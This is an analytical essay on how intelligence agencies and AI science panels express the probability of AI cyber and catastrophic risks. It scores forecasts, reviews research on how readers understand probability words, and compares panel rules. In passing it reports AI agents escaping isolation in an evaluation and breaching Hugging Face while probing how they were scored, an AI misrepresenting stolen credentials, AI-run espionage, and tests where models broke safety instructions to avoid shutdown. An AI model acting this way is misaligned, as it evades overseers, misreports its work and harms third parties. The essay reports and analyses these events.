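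Few ministers would have seen either judgment, because neither appears in the key judgements at the top of the document. Those contain seven probability terms, five of which are "almost certainly". One of these judgements is that AI will almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective, and it is hard to imagine how that could have turned out false.

Both documents also omit confidence levels, so a reader can't tell whether "unlikely" reflects secret reporting on what hostile states have built or an educated guess about where the technology is going. If it was a guess, readers should have expected the estimate to change a lot with each new model.

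### What the Safety Report found

In the first edition of the Safety Report, published in January 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues described the cyber risk from AI as growing but still limited. They said AI systems could handle tasks of low and medium difficulty and state-backed groups were exploring them as a way to survey targets, but attackers still needed expert knowledge.

The NCSC published its assessment four months later, and the two groups broadly agreed on the state of the technology. Both thought that AI made skilled attackers faster and unskilled ones somewhat more capable, and that people still had to direct an advanced attack. Only the British analysts wrote down how long they expected this to last and how likely they were to be wrong.

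In the second edition, in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI was automating more parts of cyber attacks but could not yet carry them out alone. Over a long sequence of steps, they explained, AI systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple mistakes without human help. They mentioned at least one real incident in which people had intervened only at critical decision points, but nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. They were still uncertain whether AI helped attackers or defenders more.

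That explanation was useful because a reader who knows why AI cannot yet do something also knows what to watch for. The British analysts had offered no such explanation. If a new system completed a long sequence of steps without getting lost, the main obstacle the Safety Report described would be going away. But the report gave no estimate of how soon that might happen.

### Three events

The incident in which people intervened at decision points was almost certainly the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign.

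Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The company thought this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some security researchers complained that it had published too little for outsiders to check its account. Anthropic has an interest in being seen as vigilant and in having a powerful product, so the 80% to 90% figure needs some caution.

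Other attackers also used AI. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of them had used AI to write malicious software and that attacks were becoming more autonomous. The British analysts had expected AI to give established criminals only minimal help with malicious software before 2026. These figures can't show whether the analysts were right, because the figures count attempts and don't measure how much AI helped.

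In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first survey to complete control. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it at all. Two months earlier, the Safety Report had said that AI systems got lost in long sequences of this kind. AISI cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated network and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real one.

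In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's real systems. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

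The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. This delay makes it hard to argue that a person was directing the agents.

### Did "unlikely" fail?

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance gets a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not happen and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does. To grade the British forecast, someone has to decide whether the event happened, and that depends on how they read the words "the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks".

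| What has to happen | Has it happened? | Score at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Spies or criminals attack a real victim with an advanced AI system that needs no human direction | Not on the public evidence | 0.09, if none does before the deadline |
| Any AI system does this to a real victim, whoever built it | Yes, at Hugging Face, if that attack was "advanced" | 0.49 |
| Somebody develops an AI system that can do it, even if only in a simulation | Yes, in April 2026, if an undefended network counts | 0.49 |

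Each reading has some support. The NCSC was assessing the threat from hostile people, and OpenAI's agents had no hostile person behind them. The agents also ran on the resources of one of the richest AI companies, which few criminals could match. But the analysts wrote about the "development" of such attacks, not their use by an enemy, and a successful simulation is a stage of development.

It seems fairest to count the Hugging Face break-in. The analysts' next sentence was that skilled people would need to remain in the loop, but no one was in the loop during that break-in in July 2026. This sentence risks a worse score than the forecast because it has no probability word. Read on its own, it is a claim of certainty, which scores 1, the worst possible, if it is wrong. A charitable reader would take it as an explanation of the word "unlikely", but the British guidance asks for a probability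 in every judgment so that readers don't have to guess how certain the analysts were.

The NCSC's deadline is also unclear. "To 2027" could mean until the start of 2027, about 20 months after the assessment, or until the end of that year, about 32 months after it. The 2024 document suggests the later date, because it uses "to 2025" for a period it also calls "the next two years", which would run from January 2024 to January 2026. It also refers to "the next eighteen months", and only its phrase "before 2025" has an obvious end. The break-in happened in July 2026, which is inside the window on either reading. If a scorer rejects the break-in as a counterexample, though, attackers may have another year to prove the forecast wrong.

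If the scorer counts the break-in, the 30% forecast scores 0.49, worse than a 50% forecast would have. But one event cannot show that 30% was wrong.

The break-in does say something about rival forecasters. Imagine one who had put the chance of fully automated attacks at 80%. The event was 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, times as probable on her view as on the NCSC's. A reader who had trusted them equally beforehand, and thought that one of the two must be right, should now give her view a probability of

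0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%

That is a good reason to listen to her next time, but it is far from proof.

The 2024 forecast helps the NCSC's record a little. By the end of that year, no one had publicly reported uses of AI that were clearly "more advanced" than the ones the analysts described, so it probably scores 0.09. Secret uses may have gone unreported, and the phrase is vague enough that a determined critic could find an exception. If the 2024 forecast was right and the 2025 one wrong, then one of two "unlikely" events happened. If two events are independent and each has a 30% chance, exactly one of them will happen 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so a well-calibrated analyst should often expect this result.

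The scorer needs more forecasts to catch a badly calibrated analyst. If ten independent events each have a 30% chance of happening, six or more will happen less than 5% of the time, so a scorer who found six would have reason to suspect the analyst's calibration. The NCSC publishes far too few forecasts of this kind for such a test.

Scoring every judgment in a document creates the opposite problem. Suppose that an analyst makes five safe forecasts at 97%, all of which come true, and one at 30% on an event that also happens. The average score is

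(5 × 0.0009 + 0.49) / 6 = 0.08

This score is about as good as the Canadian analysts' average, but averaging almost hides the one judgment on which a reader might have needed help. Citing only the failed forecast is unfair in the other direction, since a critic can nearly always find a forecast that failed.

### The forecasts that held

The NCSC's other judgments from 2025 look much better. Its analysts thought it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones, and almost certain that most groups other than highly capable states would use or adapt AI models that were already available.

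O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Attackers used tools that security professionals had built to test defences, and combined them with cheap open models or illicit access to commercial ones. They exploited no previously unknown weaknesses, but they could now attack faster and more persistently for little money. Some organisations lost services or suffered breaches.

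That is close to what the analysts had predicted 16 months earlier. However, the evidence comes from the agency that made the prediction, and its incident counts are hard to use as an independent check. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had disclosed earlier in 2026 that the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, or about 200 a year. But ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that the NCSC's annual review counted only 80 in the year to August 2026. Different periods or definitions may explain the gap. A rise in attacks would not by itself show how much AI contributed to it, and AI's contribution is what the analysts had forecast.

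The vague judgment that a technical surprise was likely also seems to have held, at least in the agency's own opinion. In December 2026 the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, and people don't normally call progress they had expected a "step change". But AI was improving so quickly in 2025 that almost anyone could have predicted some surprise, and because the analysts hadn't defined "surprise", they could hardly have been wrong.

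### What each document was good for

The Safety Report's cyber passages contain nothing that can be scored in this way. In February 2026 it stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. As far as anyone knows, that was a correct account of the public record, and the events of July could not make it false. The report's claim that AI could not yet carry out attacks alone was more open to challenge, because it was about what systems could do and not only what people had reported. The April simulation made that claim look out of date within two months, but proving it wrong would require showing that a system could already do this when the report was written.

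A government could use the NCSC's forecast, even though it may have been wrong. At a probability of 25%, the bottom of the "unlikely" range, a precaution is worth buying if it would prevent a loss more than four times its cost. A minister deciding in 2025 whether to fund emergency plans against automated attacks could have concluded from "unlikely" that they were probably worth the money. Bengio and colleagues gave the minister good reasons to think the risk was growing, but no way to tell whether it was closer to 3% or 30%.

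The calculation is different for a single hospital. The 30% was the chance that such attacks would exist at all, not that one would hit a particular building. Suppose that one hospital in 20 would be hit if the attacks existed, and that an attack would cost it £10 million. Its expected loss is

0.30 × 0.05 × £10 million = £150,000

so it should not spend £1 million on protection against fully automated attacks alone. A hospital manager would have learned more from one of the NCSC's less dramatic judgments. In 2025 its analysts wrote that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. A manager whose staff took a month to install security updates could see what to change, without any view on whether attacks would become fully automated.

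The NCSC analysts also saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and concluded that a large proportion of systems would almost certainly be more vulnerable than the rest. The agency is freer than the AI panels to follow such judgments with advice, because its job includes telling organisations how to protect themselves. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents an article the institute wrote with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems and detect threats.

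The Safety Report was more useful to readers who wanted the reasons behind a judgment. It cites its sources, so a specialist who doubts a claim can look up the experiment, and it reports the disagreement over whether AI favours attackers. The NCSC cites almost nothing apart from its own guidance, so anyone who doubts its "unlikely" has to trust the analysts. An official who had read both in early 2026 would have had a rough probability from the NCSC and would have known from the Safety Report what evidence should change it. When the April simulation came out, that official could have seen that 30% was now too low.

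Neither document prepared its readers well for what happened at Hugging Face. The British analysts considered hostile people who might one day no longer need to supervise their tools. Bengio and colleagues discussed cyber attacks in one section and loss of control in another. The break-in was both a cyber attack and a loss of control, and it came from a safety evaluation. The UN panel's brief explained the connection clearly in September, two months after the attack.

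Cyber attacks are also unusually favourable to analysts. Thousands happen every year, and an agency such as the NCSC sees many of them first and has secret sources that no scientific panel could match, so it can learn quickly from its mistakes. None of this applies to a permanent loss of control over AI, so the NCSC's forecast about automated attacks is a weak guide to how well a panel would forecast such a loss. The comparison does not show that intelligence analysts forecast AI better than scientists do, because Bengio and colleagues made no forecast, and if they had made one in 2025, it might well have been the same "unlikely".

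### Forecasts for 2028

The NCSC has since extended its forecasts by a year. By June 2026 it judged it highly likely that, by 2028, attackers would use AI against known weaknesses in the ageing technology of critical infrastructure. In November it published its annual review and a separate assessment to 2028, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, the agency also judged it highly likely that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, will hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. That judgment is much easier to check than the one about automated attacks.

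This forecast specifies a kind of attack, a kind of target, a country and a year. On the yardstick, "highly likely" means about 80% to 90%, so the analysts would score badly if no such attack happened. A forecast of 85% would score 0.72. They could still dispute whether a particular piece of malware was "AI-powered", since criminals rarely explain how they wrote it.

The deadline is ambiguous again. Reuters, which supplied The Straits Times' article, took "by 2028" to mean within two years, which suggests late 2028. Literally, "by 2028" means by 1 January 2028, less than 14 months after publication.

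A scorer also needs to go back to the original wording, because the probabilities change as other people repeat them. The technology trade body techUK wrote in its *NCSC Annual Review* that AI-powered malware "will likely be used" in such an attack, which is a step lower on the yardstick. If the forecast fails, scoring it at 65% gives 0.42 instead of 0.72, which makes the NCSC's error look much smaller. In June, Horne told an audience at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, that the use of AI against old infrastructure was "highly likely", as quoted in ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. RUSI reported this as "likely" in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

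The agency has also changed its own wording in the other direction. In the 2025 assessment, its analysts wrote that there was "a risk" that developers would put a quick release ahead of security. The NCSC press release announcing the assessment said developers would "almost certainly" do so. Checking the press release against events would therefore test a prediction that the analysts had not made.

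The NCSC could remove much of this uncertainty with little effort. It described its 2025 assessment as building on the one from 2024, but did not review the earlier judgments and record which had come true. If each new edition included a page doing this, its analysts would have to decide what "advanced" had meant and when "to 2025" had ended, and they would probably word their next judgments more carefully.

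## Do readers hear a warning in cautious language?

techUK and RUSI turned the NCSC's "highly likely" into "likely" by rewording it. Readers can change a forecast just as much while reading the original sentence. Psychologists have measured the gap between the probability that official writers meant and the one that readers took from the text, mostly with sentences from IPCC reports.

### What readers make of the official words

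For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. One stated that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the authors had in mind. Some saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table of terms, and the rest saw a percentage range printed next to terms such as "very likely".

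| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence included no numbers, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same meaning. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%.

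The experiment probably exaggerates how badly readers misjudge the low-probability terms. The researchers needed three sentences for each term, so they rewrote some that had used "likely" or "very likely". In one rewritten sentence, it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Anyone who misread the double negative would have given a high probability.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study from 2014, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences across 25 samples and 17 languages. In every sample, people's readings were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham Now, a university news site, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. The average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That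 Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

Averages like that one need some care. A reader can misread a term that means 5% upwards by as much as 95 points but downwards by only 5, so carelessness alone drags the average towards the middle. If 60% of readers answered 5% and the rest answered at random, averaging 50%, the overall average would be

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%

although most readers had understood the term perfectly. The medians in the table are less exposed to this problem, and they also moved towards the middle.

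Readers tend to take probability words as less extreme than the writers meant. Budescu and his colleagues worried that this would lead the public to underestimate climate change, because the IPCC uses terms such as "very likely" for its main findings. With an improbable disaster, the same habit leads readers to overestimate the danger. In an extreme example from medicine, European rules call a side effect "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, but *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies that asked people to put numbers on such words, found that on average they took "rare" to mean 10%.

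Suppose an AI panel judged a catastrophe "very unlikely" and meant a 5% chance. Many readers would take the phrase to mean something like one in three. A town that builds a barrier when the risk reaches 10%, as in the flood-barrier example, would then build one that the panel's estimate did not justify. Critics who want the panels to use probability words to convey the danger might therefore get more alarm than the estimates support.

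The pattern is weaker for intelligence reports. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, sentences from American intelligence reports. People again read the extreme terms as closer to 50% than their official definitions. But they read "likely" as 73% on average and "unlikely" as 29%, both slightly further from 50% than the midpoints of the official ranges. In one of the IPCC experiments, the averages were 54% and 44%. The American scale may be easier to understand because its ranges don't overlap, while the IPCC's do. The participants had also signed up in advance for news of a research project, so they may have been more attentive than most.

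None of these experiments tested ministers or their advisers, the AI panels' main audience. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary, saw no need to change the terms. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had raised a serious objection. That is weak evidence, because people who misread a word usually don't know it. The members of Sherman Kent's Board, for example, accepted "serious possibility" while having different odds in mind.

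### Putting the number beside the word

Official bodies usually define their probability terms in a table in the document. Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers then understand the terms as intended. Each participant gave the lowest and highest probability they thought a term was meant to convey, and the researchers measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, and the American scale defines it as 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a total spread of 19, an overlap of 53%.

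| How readers could find the official range | Average overlap | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No range given | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link ever clicked on it. In the 2014 study, participants opened the IPCC's table only one time in eight. Even a carefully designed probability scale therefore does little for most readers if it is in an annex.

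Putting the numerical range in the sentence helped in the IPCC experiments too, though by less. In the 2014 experiment, the share of interpretations that matched the IPCC's meaning rose from 27% to 40%. In the 2009 experiment, the median reader still took "very unlikely" to mean 17%, even though the range printed beside it went no higher than 10%.

The order of the word and the number matters as well. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments on different ways of writing a 20% chance. When people read "unlikely (20% chance)", they tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the very end of the possible range, which rarely or never happen. When they read "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell about evenly on either side of the correct one. So a writer who wants officials to prepare for something with a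 20% chance should put the number first.

Analysts often resist putting numbers on their judgments. Alan Barnes, who ran the Canadian unit whose forecasts proved very accurate, found that his analysts at first disliked doing so, partly because readers might think the figures were scientifically calculated. Wintle and colleagues note that, by his account, the analysts got used to numbers and paid more attention to their judgments as a result.

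### A sentence with no number to add

The UN panel could not clarify "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" by adding a probability in brackets, because its members have not agreed on one. The experiments tested only terms with an official meaning, so they can't show what probability readers attach to "may". But readers differ this much even over defined terms, so they are unlikely to agree on "may", which has no definition and can correctly be read as either 1% or 40%.

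The phrase "catastrophic outcomes" is vague too. Budescu and colleagues advised the IPCC to define an event before giving its probability, because readers may disagree about, for example, how large a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents has to be. They also found that people read "likely" as a higher probability when the event was vague than when it was precise, although the sentences differed in other ways. If the same is true of "may", an undefined catastrophe could sound more probable than a defined one.

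The UN panel published its executive summary in six languages, so a minister who reads it in Arabic or Chinese depends on the translator's choice of word for "may". *Lost in translation* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's meanings and varied more. In the 2014 study, including numbers in the text made interpretations more similar across languages. Percentages therefore have an advantage over words for the panel's aim of giving rival governments a common starting point.

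### What the press made of the UN report

The sentence about catastrophic outcomes takes up two lines of a three-page summary. It was still prominent in the coverage on 1 July 2026, but mostly in the version Yoshua Bengio gave in the United Nations press release, that science currently "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase.

Two news articles presented one co-chair's words as a finding by 40 scientists. Reuters' report, published in The Straits Times as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, opened with the absence of guarantees against catastrophic harm and attributed the point to the panel. A few days later, Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, called it the panel's "startling conclusion". Both articles also quoted the co-chair by name, but their opening lines left out his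 condition that capabilities continue to increase. The panel's own sentence about guarantees is narrower and concerns whether AI agents will violate instructions.

Neither headline made the danger sound more probable than the panel had, because "could" is as vague as "may". They did change the emphasis, since Bengio's sentence is literally about the limits of science and the headlines are about what AI might do. But an engineer who volunteers that she can't guarantee a particular bridge is safe expects people to worry about that bridge, and Bengio presumably expected people to worry about AI.

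The UN had already turned a statement of ignorance into a warning before the press did. In its press release, the UN said that the panel "warns" that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI, and the web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this the report's "central warning". UN News' *‘The science is here’* has a section headed "Better world or catastrophic harm?", and its list of the panel's warnings includes several sentences that the summary presents as plain findings.

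Other outlets covered the same text differently. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) does not mention danger in its headline, although the article quotes Bengio's sentence about catastrophic harm. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) leaves out catastrophe and describes the report as "careful not to read as a doom document". By contrast, The Jerusalem Post's headline, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, seems to combine Bengio's remarks about catastrophic harm with those about scientific understanding.

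Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that "careful, hedged, evidence-based warnings are quiet by nature", and that they lose to loud ones in the present information system, according to the United Nations transcript. Judging by these articles, she was half right. The panel's vaguest claim made headlines because of the word "catastrophic", regardless of the verb used with it. But Reuters' story did not mention the laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A reader would have learned that the panel was worried, but not much about why, and nothing about how likely it thought the danger was.

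### Yugoslavia, October 1990

Supporters of intelligence-style judgments hope that a clear estimate will prompt action where a hedged report doesn't. The October 1990 American estimate on Yugoslavia is hard to reconcile with that hope. Its analysts wrote that the federal system would stop working within a year and that the country would probably dissolve within two. They expected an armed uprising by the Albanians of Kosovo and "intractable and bitter" violence.

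Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, eight months later. By the end of April 1992, Macedonia and Bosnia had left as well, and Serbia and Montenegro had formed a new state from what remained. The forecast of a breakup was unusually accurate. But the analysts had thought a full-scale war between the republics unlikely. Croatia was at war with the Serbian-dominated federal army within a year, and about 100,000 people died in Bosnia between 1992 and 1995. The uprising they expected in Kosovo did not come until the late 1990s.

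In *Unheeded Warning of War* (2017), Gregory Treverton and Renanah Miles examine why policymakers ignored the estimate. Policymakers were also dealing with Iraq's occupation of Kuwait in August, German reunification in October, and the ongoing breakup of the Soviet Union. American policy was to support a united and democratic Yugoslavia, and officials feared that publicly abandoning unity would speed Yugoslavia's breakup and encourage separatists in the Soviet republics. In June 1991, four days before the declarations of independence, Secretary of State James Baker went to Belgrade to argue for unity.

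In November 1990 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence expected Yugoslavia to break apart, most probably within 18 months, and thought civil war highly likely. The article was more alarming about war than the estimate itself and proved closer to what happened. Policy did not change after the article either, so secrecy did not cause the failure.

The estimate also gave officials a reason to do nothing, because its analysts judged that the United States and its allies could do little to preserve Yugoslav unity. Even a 95% probability of breakup would not justify spending on action that could not prevent it. But diplomats might still have pressed the republics to agree on borders and minority rights before they separated, or sent observers early. Nobody knows whether that would have saved lives, and the judgment that a full-scale war was unlikely made the question seem less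 pressing.

By contrast, the UN panel's report includes measures but puts no probability on the harms they might prevent. At the briefing, Ressa could list measures such as independent testing, incident reporting and lending technical staff to regulators, but an official deciding what to spend also needs to know how likely the harms are.

One ignored estimate does not prove that clear estimates are useless. The American and British warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine were also specific, and both governments sent Ukraine weapons in the weeks before the attack. Their officials could respond in a way that did not conflict with what they already wanted.

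### After a false alarm

A panel that warns more plainly will sometimes warn of things that don't happen, and many scientists fear the public will then stop listening. The best evidence on this comes from American weather forecasting, where about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared the harm from tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that a similar tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher, as one would expect if people had learned to ignore the warnings.

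Surveys, by contrast, have found little sign that false alarms stop people from acting on warnings. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter, and people generally believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. In *Crying Wolf*, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms played little part in decisions to evacuate. Surveys rely on what people say they did, a weakness that casualty counts don't have, but casualty counts can't show that disbelief was the cause. Taken together, the evidence suggests that false alarms probably do some harm, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried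 wolf implies.

A false alarm is not necessarily a mistake. Sheltering from a tornado costs a few minutes, so it is worth doing even when the chance of being hit is small. The same applies to an AI panel that warns of a grave harm with a 10% chance. If it gave five such warnings about independent events, and 10% was exactly right each time, the chance that nothing would happen after any of them is

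0.9⁵ = 59%

The panel would then have been wrong five times in the eyes of its critics, without having made an error.

People seem more likely to follow a warning that states the probability. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide night after night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided, but telling them the probability of freezing improved both.

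Weather forecasts are only loosely comparable to AI warnings, because people see the result of a forecast by the next morning and can learn how far to trust it, while the harms that AI panels discuss may be years away. Scientists also react to false alarms. When no Arctic ozone hole opened in 1992, NASA resolved to keep quiet until it had a complete story. If a panel writes only that a harm "may" happen and it doesn't, the panel has not strictly issued a false alarm, but readers who took "may" to mean 40% will remember one. A panel that had written "10%" could at least point to the figure.

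## Can a consensus body be given the power to warn?

The UN panel's mandate bars its members from recommending policies or assessing military uses of AI, but not from publishing probabilities. Yoshua Bengio is just as free to publish them as chair of the International AI Safety Report, and the IPCC does so in all its major reports even though governments have to approve the summaries. The AI panels therefore gave no odds on a catastrophe mostly by choice. Rules have more effect on how quickly a panel can speak and whether anyone has to respond.

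### Four sets of rules

The European Union also has a panel, which advises the European Commission on enforcing the EU's AI Act. Of the four bodies below, only this panel has a formal power to send an alert.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Governments agree on an outline | Governments chose the subject, and the chair and writers decide the rest | The General Assembly set the scope, and members can add briefs on new developments | The AI Act lists its tasks |
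| Who approves the text | 195 governments, line by line, for the summary | The chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus | The panel's members |
| How dissent appears | On record, if a government asks | As disputes between cited experts | As disagreements in the field, without members' names | Article 90, on alerts, has no rule about it |
| Time to publish | Five to seven years for a full cycle | About a year, with shorter updates | A year for reports, about ten weeks for the first brief | No fixed schedule |
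| Power to send an alert | None | None | None, though a brief can serve as one | Yes, to the Commission |

The IPCC's rules slow it down the most. Even its single-topic special reports take years. Governments at the Paris climate conference invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015, and it published the report in October 2018. IPCC authors attend the approval sessions and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, so governments can soften a finding more easily than they can invent one.

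In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn that political interests can dilute findings when policymakers take part in the drafting. They see a particular risk where uncertainty is great, such as in assigning likelihoods to future scenarios. Critics want AI panels to make this kind of statement. A government would find it much easier to weaken a sentence about the odds of losing control of AI than one about sea level, which is backed by decades of measurements.

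Governments had a voice in the Safety Report but no veto. According to Pouget and colleagues, the British government alone set the procedures for the first report and gave the chair full editorial control. When an interim version came out in May 2024, Ireland's representative published a short dissent, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative". In an IPCC session, Ireland could have held up the summary until the other delegations changed the wording. Readers of the Safety Report instead got both the text and the objection, much as they do when an agency dissents from an intelligence estimate.

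In the autumn of 2025, Bengio's team released two shorter updates between editions of its report, so the chair could presumably release an urgent one. But the first report relied entirely on published sources, and Pouget and colleagues point out that it had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. The first signs of a new danger often appear inside a company, and a panel that relies on published sources would not see them until the company chose to disclose them.

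The UN panel is similarly independent. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief, it stated that its secretariat helps with logistics and, on request, with substance, but that the UN does not review or approve its findings. The panel's ban on military subjects is a stricter limit. In November 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a few companies, and called this "an extremely dangerous development", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The UN created the panel to inform governments about AI, but the ban prevents it from assessing that danger.

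Intelligence services can warn about some AI risks but not others. An American estimate does not usually cover a military AI system that an American company builds for American forces, and the UN panel's mandate does not cover it either.

### The EU's qualified alert

The Commission appointed the EU panel's 60 independent experts in early June 2026. They serve for two years and can be reappointed. No country may have more than three of its citizens on the panel, and members do not represent their employers or governments, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*. Bengio is a member, so he belongs to three of the four bodies in the table.

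The panel's work is closer to that of a regulator's technical staff than to the IPCC's. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists its areas of work as the classification of models, methods for evaluating them, and systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market. La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell’Unione Europea* adds that the panel must alert the authorities to such risks.

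Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel may do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk, a classification that puts heavier duties on the company. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

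"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which suits a warning because a panel that waited for proof would often be too late. "Concrete identifiable risk" is much more restrictive. The panel has to identify a model and a danger, and the alert must include a contact at the company, the facts and the panel's reasons. Members could not easily use an alert to say that safeguards in general were falling behind, as the UN panel has been telling governments. In Jack Davis's terms, Article 90 lets the EU panel give tactical warnings, which concern a specific danger, but it is poorly suited to strategic ones.

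Article 90 does not specify how many members must agree to issue an alert. The legislators left the alert procedure to a separate Commission regulation. The threshold matters because a simple majority of 60 members is 31, while a unanimity rule would let one member block any alert.

After an alert, the Commission informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and then "may" use its powers to look into the matter. It can demand documents, test the model itself, and ask the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. It has to tell the Board about any measures it takes. But Article 90 sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to act on the alert or answer the panel.

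There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and that the Commission confirmed developers of some of the most advanced models had received them. The article does not mention an alert, and the Commission can send such requests without one. But Article 90 does not require alerts to be published, so the panel could have sent one without the public knowing.

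The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, about five weeks after the panel's appointment, was an obvious early test. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported a complaint from a European association of small technology companies that Europe's response "has been silence". But the panel had reasons not to act. The Commission could not yet use its powers, and it had presumably read about the break-in in the news, so an alert would have told it little. If a model was not yet on the European market, lawyers could also have disputed whether the Act covered it.

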